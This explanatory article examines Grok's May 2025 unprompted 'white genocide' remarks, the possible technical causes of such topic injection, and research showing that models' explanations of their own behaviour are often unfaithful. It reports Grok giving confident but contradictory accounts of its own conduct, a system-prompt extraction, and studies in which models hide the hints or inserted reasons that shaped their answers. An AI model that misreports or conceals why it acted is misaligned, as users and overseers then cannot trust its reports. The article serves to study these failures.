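# Why chatbots raise topics nobody asked about, and how to check their explanations

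## What is unprompted topic injection, and what can cause it?

In May 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how many times the television network HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then, without transition, added a paragraph on claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Nolan and Smith (2025) collected this exchange and several like it in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reports that a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a digression on attacks on white farmers.

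Unprompted topic injection occurs when a model raises a topic that neither the user's request nor the conversation calls for. The definition concerns only relevance, so the added paragraph may be true, false or noncommittal, and the rest of the reply may be good. A false statement about South Africa in reply to a question about South Africa is a different fault, because it is on topic. The definition also leaves the cause open, because very different causes can produce the same paragraph. Some of them are text that the user cannot see, and the paragraph may be relevant to that text.

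### How a model produces a reply

Grok, ChatGPT and Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) all run on large language models. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they write one token at a time. The context is all the text the model can read while it writes: the user's question, the earlier conversation, the reply so far, and usually a good deal of text the user never sees. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. The computer uses the context and the weights to calculate activations, which are temporary numbers that differ for every text. The last step of the calculation turns the activations into a probability for each possible next token.

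Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the calculation. In symbols, each token is a draw from P(next token | context, weights). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes avoiding nonsensical output by considering only the tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Because the model samples tokens randomly, the same question can bring up South Africa in one reply and not in the next. Each token also becomes part of the context for later ones, so a small influence can have a large effect. Once a reply contains the words "Regarding South Africa", the most likely continuation is a paragraph about South Africa.

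When a user asks why the topic came up, the model gives a self-explanation, which is its account of why it behaved as it did. It generates this explanation the same way it generated the odd reply, from a context that now includes that reply and the new question. It receives no written log of the earlier calculation. So for each possible cause, it matters whether the cause left any text that the model can still read.

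### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places in the context before the conversation starts, usually out of the user's sight. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, compares it to a program's settings. System prompts can be long. In May 2025, Claude's was 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 for one of the models in ChatGPT.

Unlike a setting, which switches something on or off, a sentence in a system prompt is more text for the model to read, and it works by shifting the probabilities of what comes next. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt, then removed it because of the toxic posts that followed. Commenting afterward in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University said that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts".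 An instruction about how to treat a subject can therefore lead the model to raise it.

This route leaves unusually good evidence, a piece of text in the operator's records, ideally with a date and the name of whoever changed it. Some operators publish part of this text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the other versions.

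When the user asks for an explanation, the model can read the system prompt text if it is still there. If the operator has since deleted the line, the model works from the new prompt and has no evidence that an older one existed.

### Other text that enters the context

Much of the text a chatbot receives along with a user's question is added automatically. In spring 2025 the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not requested. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) explains that the name probably came from a detailed summary of his past conversations, which gave Half Moon Bay as his home and which ChatGPT inserted into the context of each new conversation. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes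 a user who was no longer married, asked for a portrait based on ChatGPT's memories, and got one with a wedding ring. Users have since become even less involved in what goes into the summary. According to OpenAI's description of the feature, which Reece (2026) reproduced, a background process draws on many conversations without waiting for a request to remember something.

Search results enter the context in the same way, when the software fetches pages and adds their text. Automatic reminders do too. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send, including one for long conversations that it adds to the end of the user's message. The same prompt warns that users can write text there and pass it off as Anthropic's. The model receives all of this as text, and the label on a passage does not prove who wrote it.

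The operator may keep a record of what its software inserted. Users can see some of it, such as a list of saved memories, but rarely the full context of a given reply. The model can read all of the inserted text while it stays in the context, so its explanation of its own reply can be useful. When asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before, which was true. In September 2026, Claude described to him, in some detail, rules for ending a conversation that were missing from the published prompt, and attributed them to additional blocks in its context. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reasonably took this as evidence of unpublished instructions.

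Still, a chatbot can read a passage in its context without knowing how that passage affected its output. ChatGPT also said it had added the sign to match the gravel, plants and mural in the photograph. The context couldn't show how much of the sign was due to the mural and how much to the memory.

### Training

A topic can also come from the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model that has learned from large amounts of text into a chatbot. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. People write some of the examples and existing models write others, so one model's habits can pass to another. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to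 make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users.

A score applies to the whole reply, not only to the quality its designers had in mind. If playful replies score well and many of them happen to contain the same word, training makes that word more likely too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward of this kind.

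Training leaves traces in the model's weights and in the company's archive. The weights are an enormous collection of numbers, none labeled with the example or score that produced it. The archive holds the training examples, the scores and saved intermediate versions of the model. When a user asks for an explanation, the model can consult neither, because it runs on its weights without reading them, and the archive is not in its context unless someone puts it there.

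### Steering

Whoever runs a model can also steer it, which means altering its activations while it is working to make a concept stronger or weaker, without changing the text or the weights. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration in which most replies mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, including advice to spend ten dollars on its toll.

The operator's software records steering as a setting that specifies which concept was amplified and by how much, but the model's context contains no text about it. If a model can detect steering at all, it must do so from its altered activations or guess from the strange text it has already written. Unlike the other causes, steering as an explanation for a surprise in a commercial product also implies that someone acted deliberately. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that "one doesn’t do that by accident".

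### Faults in the serving software

Finally, the systems that run the model can malfunction. In late August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A few users who wrote in English got replies with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

These were stray tokens, not a coherent paragraph on South African politics. Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a stray word may not pull the rest of the reply off topic, even though each token depends on those before it. A fault that put the wrong text into the context could produce a coherent foreign topic, but none of the three bugs in the postmortem did that. This kind of fault is therefore the least likely cause when the intrusion is fluent and always about the same thing.

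The evidence is in deployment records and in the pattern of failures across dates and machines. The Thai greeting appeared only on Anthropic's own service, not on other companies' platforms that offer Claude. Even Anthropic can find this evidence hard to use. One of the other bugs was intermittent, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could view. A model asked about the Thai word had the word in its transcript but no information about the software that put it there.

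### Guessing the route from the symptoms

While the cause of Grok's behaviour was still unknown, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that he suspected the system prompt. He reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and would have taken much longer to make.

The argument from relevance is weak. Riedl pointed out in the same article that fine-tuning can go too far and make a model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere, and mentions of goblins later appeared well outside the setting in which they had been rewarded. Guzdial also described Grok as ignoring the questions, but in the HBO and baseball exchanges it answered them before changing the subject.

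Guzdial's argument from speed is better. Grok's outburst lasted only hours. When OpenAI wanted to undo a bad update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night for quick relief, while the return to the earlier model, begun on the Monday, took around 24 hours. But an operator can presumably switch off steering quickly too, and some software faults end as soon as engineers reverse a change, so the symptoms alone would not have established that the prompt was the cause. Guzdial's guess did match xAI's later explanation. In the statement reported in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

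### What it means for something to be the cause

To say that a factor causes a topic to appear is to make a comparison:

effect = (rate of the topic with the factor present) − (rate of the topic with the factor absent and all else equal)

Anthropic had added an example to Claude's system prompt in which a request for a birthday banner leads to a drawing of a skateboarding axolotl. In his article on song lyrics, Willison wondered whether Claude's responses would now include axolotls slightly more often. Someone with the means could test this with an ablation, which involves removing one suspected cause, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring what changes. They could run 1,000 requests for children's drawings with the example in the prompt, then the same 1,000 without it. If 30 axolotls appeared with the example and 10 without it (invented numbers), the rates would be 3% and 1%, so the effect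 would be two percentage points.

The same figures can't tell us for certain whether the example caused any particular axolotl drawing. About 10 of the 30 axolotls would have appeared without it. If the example never prevents an axolotl, there is about a two in three chance that it caused any given one. That makes it a reasonable guess, but a model that said "I drew an axolotl because of the example in my instructions" would be claiming more than the experiment supports.

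For all else to be equal, the weights, requests, stored memories, method of drawing tokens and serving software must all match. Willison once asked ChatGPT to guess where a photograph had been taken, then realized that it could tell his home town from earlier chats and had to start the experiment again. Comparing different groups of users is also risky, because people who choose a whimsical setting may also ask more whimsical questions.

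Causes can also work together. OpenAI's early assessment of its April 2025 update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to make the model too flattering. When two factors produce a result only jointly, removing either one eliminates the whole effect. A test that removes one factor at a time will therefore attribute the full effect to each of them, even though neither is solely responsible.

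The effort the comparison takes depends heavily on the suspected cause. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, but the strict test of a reward signal requires training a second model without that signal.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "Why did it bring that up?" may be asking whether the chatbot raised the topic as described, what triggered it in this reply, or how the tendency arose. Each question requires different evidence.

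Confirming that a chatbot raised a topic unprompted requires a record of the full exchange, and second-hand copies may be incomplete. NDTV's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok instructed by creators* presents the South Africa paragraph as Grok's response to the HBO question but leaves out the part that answered it, which makes the reply look stranger than it was. The company's stored copy would show the full reply. Investigators would look for that copy in a log audit, which examines stored prompts, replies, software changes and training records. To show a pattern, they would have to count how often the topic appears across many replies.

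The trigger is whatever made the model raise the topic in a particular reply, such as a line in the system prompt or an old memory. The origin is whatever created the tendency, such as the training that made the model respond to that line as it did, or the decision of whoever wrote the line. The same reply can have both kinds of cause. For example, a personality setting may bring out a habit that an earlier reward created, and deleting the setting would then leave the habit in the weights. A chatbot that says its training "over-weighted" some subject is at best describing the origin. Even if it were correct, that explanation would not tell the user why the subject came up in a reply about HBO.

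## What did Grok say when asked why it kept raising South Africa?

Users of X began to notice Grok's digressions on the afternoon of 14 May 2025. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries* describes a user who asked Grok to discuss someone else on X in the style of a pirate. Grok opened with "Argh, matey", wrote that it had found no lore about the person, and went on to discuss farm attacks in South Africa, still in pirate talk. Gizmodo's *Grok AI is replying to random tweets with information about white genocide* reports that its journalists replied to an old photograph of a puppy with "@grok is this true?" and got a paragraph on white genocide. Many of Grok's other replies that afternoon were normal.

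Grok stopped raising South Africa within a few hours. Gizmodo's puppy reply had disappeared by 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, and by Thursday morning, Quartz reported, xAI had removed nearly all of the others. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, so reporters and users asked Grok instead.

### xAI's statement

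xAI finally posted an explanation late on Thursday, 15 May. It said that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on the 14th there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had got around the company's usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

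xAI's statement gave a precise time for the change but few other details. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how it got past the review. xAI also didn't explain why users only began to complain in the afternoon, hours after the change, though perhaps nobody noticed the early replies.

### Grok's explanations side by side

Grok's first explanations were unprompted. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes its reply to a user who asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, then turned to South Africa and added, "I’m instructed to accept white genocide as real". The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s AI firm blames unauthorised change for chatbot’s rant* (2025) has a similar reply to the question "Are we fucked?", in which Grok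 said it was accepting the genocide as real "based on the provided facts".

On Wednesday, CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to discuss white genocide specifically. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that Grok first answered that it appeared so, but had changed its answer to no by Thursday morning.

The explanation about training data comes in two versions. Grok gave one to Mediaite, which published it in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025). The other, which blames an "over-weighted subset of training data", has a weaker source. A reader pasted it into a comment under an article in the newsletter The Present Age (2025), with a link to the shared Grok chat. The wording is close enough to Mediaite's version that there is little reason to think the reader made it up.

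The last explanation, about a "rogue employee", appeared under xAI's post on Thursday night. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports another answer, which Grok gave to CNN.

| When | Who asked | Grok's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 May | Nobody | It is "instructed" to accept the genocide as real | Thompson; The Guardian |
| Wednesday | An X user, about the HBO reply | Its creators at xAI instructed it | VentureBeat |
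| Wednesday | An X user, asking for more about the instruction | It had no such instruction; later in the thread, the claim came from "user-provided facts" | CNN |
| Wednesday | CNN | It failed to leave an "incorrect topic" once it had raised it | CNN |
| Wednesday | CNBC | It "appears" that someone instructed it, probably under Musk's influence | CNBC |
| Thursday 15 May, morning | CNBC | Nobody programmed it to promote such ideas | CNBC |
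| By late Thursday morning | Fortune | Its creators at xAI instructed it, and the problem is now fixed | Nolan and Smith |
| Thursday | Mediaite | A fine-tuning update "over-weighted" the topic | Mediaite |
| Not stated | Not stated | A "temporary bug" in how it processed training data, with no command from xAI or Musk | Quartz |
| Not stated, after the fix | A newsletter reader, apparently | An "over-weighted subset of training data", with no directive from xAI | The Present Age |
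| Thursday night | An X user, under xAI's statement | A "rogue employee" changed its prompt | VentureBeat |
| Friday 16 May | CNN | The rogue employee, and perhaps also discussions on X or training data | CNN |

On Wednesday, some of Grok's answers already said it had been given an instruction, while others denied it. On Thursday morning, CNBC got a denial while Fortune published a full admission. The dates therefore don't support a sequence in which Grok first admitted to the instruction, then retracted the admission under pressure and finally settled on the company's account.

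The wording of the question may account for some of the disagreement. Fortune asked Grok to explain particular replies, including the one about HBO. CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it, and Grok denied something slightly different, that it had been programmed to give answers "promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". But wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because Grok gave a different answer to a question much like CNBC's. User Mag's *Elon Musk's Grok AI won't stop talking* quotes its reply to a user who asked whether Musk had altered it. Grok blamed the "massive stew" of public information in its training data and suggested that the episode was "not a Musk conspiracy".

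### What Grok could read when it answered

Suppose a user replied to the HBO digression on Wednesday afternoon and asked where it had come from. Grok's context would then have included the thread, with its own odd reply, and, if xAI's statement is right, the altered prompt. Grok could have repeated the instruction in that prompt.

By Thursday the replies had stopped, and xAI had restored the earlier version of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If someone then asked Grok about the replies in a new session (a conversation with no history), the model's input no longer included the instruction or the odd reply. It included only the restored prompt, the question, and whatever Grok's software fetched from the web and X.

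Grok had access to news of the incident when it answered Fortune. Its answer said that the problem "has since been addressed" and that many of the replies were gone. Both were true but happened after the replies in question, so Grok can't have learned them in training or from the altered prompt. Unless it guessed correctly, it got them from text someone had written about the incident.

Grok cited sources in some of its answers. In the one that VentureBeat reproduced on Wednesday, Grok said that its creators had instructed it, and cited a Wikipedia article on farm attacks. For the suggestion that Musk was behind it, Grok cited a post on X from the same day. It also cited an Indian newspaper article in a sentence about users noticing its digressions, but dated the article 25 March, seven weeks before the digressions began. In CNBC's Wednesday answer, Grok also referred to users' posts and press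 reports, and argued from them that the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment".

So even Grok's early statements that it had been instructed to raise the topic are weaker evidence than they seem. On Wednesday evening, many people on X were saying that xAI or Musk had instructed Grok to do it. Grok would probably have reported an instruction if there was one in its context, but it might easily have reported one without it after reading those posts.

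Grok also mentioned instructions when nobody had asked about them, in answers about Kennedy and about whether we are all doomed. It could conceivably have copied these remarks from other users' posts, but a question about Kennedy is unlikely to make it search for theories about Grok. These replies are therefore the best evidence among Grok's own words that something in its context told it how to treat South Africa. Most of the originals are gone, however, and Landymore warns in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that he could not verify all of the screenshots in circulation.

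### Answers that repeat the news, and news that repeats the answers

The "over-weighted" answer in the newsletter comment includes two links. One is to a Business Insider article about Grok's posts and, judging by its URL, the explanation for them. The other is to an NDTV article whose headline contradicts the answer by stating that Grok's creators had instructed it.

The answer in the comment also resembles press coverage. Quartz had reported that Grok blamed a "temporary bug" and a misalignment in how it processed its training data, and that it denied any direct command from xAI or Musk. The answer likewise blames a "technical glitch" and a "temporary misalignment", mentions training data, and says there was no directive. Grok may have been repeating coverage of its own earlier statements. The links don't prove this, because they show which pages the answer cites, not where each phrase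 came from. But if the articles were quoting the chatbot, a user who took the links as independent support for the explanation would have been misled.

The source of Grok's "rogue employee" explanation is easier to trace. A user replied to xAI's statement by asking whether Grok was in timeout. Grok answered that "some rogue employee" had changed its prompts without permission on 14 May and made it produce a canned political response against xAI's values. It also mentioned the publication of the prompts and the 24-hour team. Nearly all of this was in xAI's statement, and Grok retold it in a jokier voice. NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* quotes a follow-up in which a user hinted that the culprit was Musk. Grok called this unlikely, partly because "xAI's statement makes it sound like an internal employee screw-up", which presents the claim as an inference from the statement.

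The phrase "rogue employee", however, is not in the press release. xAI wrote only that it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an insider was responsible but doesn't quite say so. By Friday, CNN and NDTV were reporting that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", with the words in quotation marks. The phrase most likely came from Grok's reply, though it is common enough that journalists could have come up with it themselves. If it did come from Grok, the news outlets attributed a chatbot's embellishment of xAI's statement to the company.

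### The instruction that Tufekci obtained

Only one exchange produced what looked like the actual text of the change. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist, got Grok to print what it called its "verbatim" system prompt. The passage, which Landymore reproduces, tells Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real, to count farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated, and to acknowledge that the issue is complex. It also tells Grok to include this perspective in its responses, "even if the query is unrelated". Grok said the text had entered its system on Wednesday.

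The final clause would explain why Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations, which is the strangest part of the episode. The line about complexity would explain the hand-wringing tone of replies like the one about HBO, in which Grok claimed to be skeptical of both sides. If someone had simply told Grok to treat the genocide as real, its replies would probably have endorsed the claim more firmly.

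But Grok could also have invented a prompt that explained its behaviour this neatly, since descriptions of the behaviour were all over X. Tufekci herself pointed out that Grok might have hallucinated the prompt, that is, fluently made it up. The word "verbatim" isn't evidence that the prompt was real, because Grok would have used it either way.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought Grok had made up the wording but pieced together roughly what happened. He thought the instruction had gone to a separate program, which searched the web and X and then placed a "Post Analysis" in Grok's context. If so, Grok's own system prompt would not have contained the instruction, and asking Grok to print that prompt would not have revealed the real wording.

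Two of the replies fit Fraser's idea fairly well. In the Guardian's example, Grok accepted the genocide as real "based on the provided facts", and CNN found it attributing its earlier claim to "specific user-provided facts", though no user had provided any. A model given an analysis of unclear origin in its input might well describe it that way. But Fraser's main evidence was also Grok's remarks, in this case about the Post Analysis, so his theory depends on the source whose reliability is in question. xAI's statement doesn't settle the matter. It refers to the "response bot's prompt", which most newspapers took to mean the system prompt, but Fraser's arrangement would also involve a prompt.

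xAI could have settled it by publishing the line. Its statement did not include the text, and there is no sign in the later coverage that the company ever confirmed Tufekci's version. A week after the incident The Decoder was still captioning it as Grok's temporary system prompt "according to Grok". The company was capable of being more forthcoming: after Grok's toxic posts in July 2025 it quoted the lines it held responsible, as Willison (2025) recorded.

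### February's instruction about Musk and Trump

Three months earlier, in February 2025, Grok had accurately disclosed an instruction. X users noticed that it was leaving out sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok told them that it had to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

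Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, acknowledged the change and said an employee had made it without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI withdrew it once users complained. The company pointed out that the employee used to work at OpenAI, which doesn't seem very relevant.

The February incident shows that Grok could report an instruction accurately while it was in force. This is a reason to take Grok's early claims in May more seriously than a random chatbot's, but it doesn't authenticate Tufekci's text. In February, someone at xAI confirmed what the instruction said, whereas in May the company confirmed only that an instruction existed and that it concerned "a political topic".

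Even a confirmed prompt line may not explain all of a chatbot's behavior. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI had removed the February instruction. In April tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's guess, a reasonable one, is that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

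### Which explanation came closest

If xAI's statement is accurate, Grok's first explanation was the most accurate. Grok said on Wednesday that it had an instruction about South Africa, and xAI said on Thursday night that a change to the prompt had given it one. The two accounts differ on who was responsible. Grok attributed the instruction to "my creators at xAI", which suggests company policy, while xAI said the change was unauthorized. Grok could not determine whether a line in its prompt had been through the proper review, so its account is very weak evidence on this point. xAI's account is stronger evidence, but the company had an obvious interest in calling the change unauthorized, and it published nothing that would let anyone check.

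The explanation Grok gave Mediaite was much worse. According to it, a fine-tuning update in May had given too much weight to the "embeddings" of the white genocide topic (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) because the topic was popular on X and had a "sensitive" tag. A "proactive context rule" had then supposedly misfired, and xAI had supposedly fixed everything by the end of the day by "rebalancing embeddings and tightening triggers". xAI mentioned none of this and blamed an edit to the prompt, so the two accounts of what changed on 14 May are incompatible.

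Yet Mediaite's answer sounds the most like an engineer's. It gives a mechanism, a cause for the mechanism and a repair, and expresses no doubt. CNBC's Wednesday answer was closer to the company's account and said only that an instruction "appears" to have existed. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that when a user asked why its posts were vanishing, Grok replied that the reason was "unclear" and guessed that X's moderation policies were responsible. So Grok could express doubt, but it didn't express more of it when its answers were further from the company's account. The confession that Fortune received and the denial in the newsletter comment are equally fluent and confident in tone, and both end with a promise to stay relevant.

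On Thursday morning, with no statement from xAI, a user who had several of these answers could not have told from the wording which one was right. People who ignored Grok's explanations guessed the cause about as well. The investor Paul Graham, looking only at the off-topic replies, said they seemed like the buggy behaviour "you get from a recently applied patch".

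## Why is a model's explanation of its own behaviour weak evidence?

When a user asks a chatbot why it brought up South Africa, the chatbot writes its explanation the same way it wrote the odd reply, and nothing in that process looks up the cause. The explanation will be true only by luck or if something that shapes it also carries information about the cause.

A model's explanation depends partly on how the question is worded. "Why did you bring this up?" implies that there was a reason, so the model is more likely to give one than to decline. "Did someone program you to do this?" suggests a particular reason. Models also learn from large amounts of text in which people blame misbehaving software on bugs, bad data and careless employees, so they readily produce these explanations. Later training favours replies that people find clear and helpful, and a person who can't check an explanation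 can only judge how it reads. The explanation also depends on the rest of the context, including the odd reply itself and any news articles the software has fetched about it.

Once the reply begins "This was due to", some cause has to follow, and random token sampling may determine which one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that a model can explain itself differently on two runs with identical input. Two people could therefore ask Grok the same question a minute apart and get different causes.

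A confabulation is a plausible account that a model produces without access to the facts it claims to report. Unlike a lie, it doesn't require the model to have a true answer to hide.

### Asking in the same conversation or a new one

If the user asks about the odd reply directly below it, the model can usually read the whole exchange and the system prompt. A language model calculates activations for each token in a series of layers, and it uses the activations of earlier tokens when it writes later ones. Chat software usually caches these activations to avoid repeating the calculation, and it can recalculate them from the same text if it has discarded them. So part of the model's internal state from when it wrote "Regarding South Africa" is also available when it answers the question.

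In principle, the model could use its cached activations to report what pushed it toward the topic. But these activations are unlabelled numbers that training has shaped for predicting text, and a model that can use them to predict text can't necessarily describe them. To test whether models can ever describe their activations, researchers have injected concepts into them.

In a new conversation, the activations that produced the odd reply are gone. A user can paste the reply in, but the model will then process it in a different context. If a hidden instruction or a search result prompted the reply and is now missing, the same words will produce different activations. The model is then in roughly the same position as an outside reader, except that it has the same weights, provided the company hasn't changed the model since. Another company's chatbot might explain the reply about as well.

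Staying in the same conversation doesn't fully solve this either, because chat software may drop old messages from a long conversation or leave out the model's earlier reasoning, and an operator can replace the system prompt between messages.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can give the wrong account of something it did a moment ago, even with the whole conversation available. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found that it combines two parallel calculations to get 95. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the exact last digit from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

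The researchers then asked Claude, in the same conversation, how it had got the answer. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. That method does give 95, but it isn't the one the model used.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. The two skills came from different parts of its training, and nothing forced them to match. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation, so they could conceivably have missed a carrying step, but the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer.

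People's explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, people who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that in such cases people work out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, and mistake it for something they observed in themselves. Their explanations can still be right, but mainly when the real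 cause is also the one an onlooker would guess.

### Planting a cause and asking about it

To measure how often a model's explanations miss the real cause of its behaviour, researchers need to know that cause, and the easiest way is to introduce it themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. An explanation can therefore fail by omitting a factor that changed the decision or by citing one that didn't.

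Most experiments have tested whether models' explanations leave out something that influenced their answers. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts in 2023, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which companies train to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

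Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Young then used a language model to judge whether the model had acknowledged in its trace that it relied on the hint.

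| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

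Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't reliably better.

These percentages depend a lot on the method of measurement. A second method, which counted characteristic phrases first and used judges only for unclear cases, put the overall figure at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgment. Some of the changed answers may also have been chance. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers switched to it. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the claimed earlier conversation, the models were right not to mention it, and 35.5% is too low. But chance alone is unlikely to explain three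 thousand missing acknowledgments.

Users also tend to see less than the judge did. A rougher keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young says the models suppressed what they had acknowledged in their traces. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it, but a user who reads only the answer will still usually miss the acknowledgement.

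### "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before it answers, whereas the users who questioned Grok asked for an explanation afterward. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such after-the-fact explanations more directly. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, chosen so that one item (here Einstein) almost always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace as though the model had written it. In one version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. In a milder version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

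Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists. With the extreme version, it appeared in 26% of lists from DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% from two Qwen models, so the inserted sentence caused most of the omissions. The researchers then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned the item. After the extreme version, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 5.1% of the time, the larger Qwen model 17.9% and the smaller one 1.0%. The models usually gave a respectable reason unrelated to the insertion, such as representing a diversity of fields.

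The rates were higher under the milder version, at 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses, apparently including those in which the item was still on the list. Under the milder version, DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item 44% of the time. If those lists count in the total, its rate among lists that lacked the item would be about 63% rather than 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate under the extreme version only from 5.1% to about 7%.

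Models may have avoided the extreme reason because their training discourages them from saying they hate humans. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models wrote their substitute reasons, which the researchers interpret as concealment. A simpler possibility is that the models wrote what people usually write when they defend leaving someone off a list. Either way, the reader gets a sensible explanation that doesn't describe the cause.

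### Reports that follow the surrounding text

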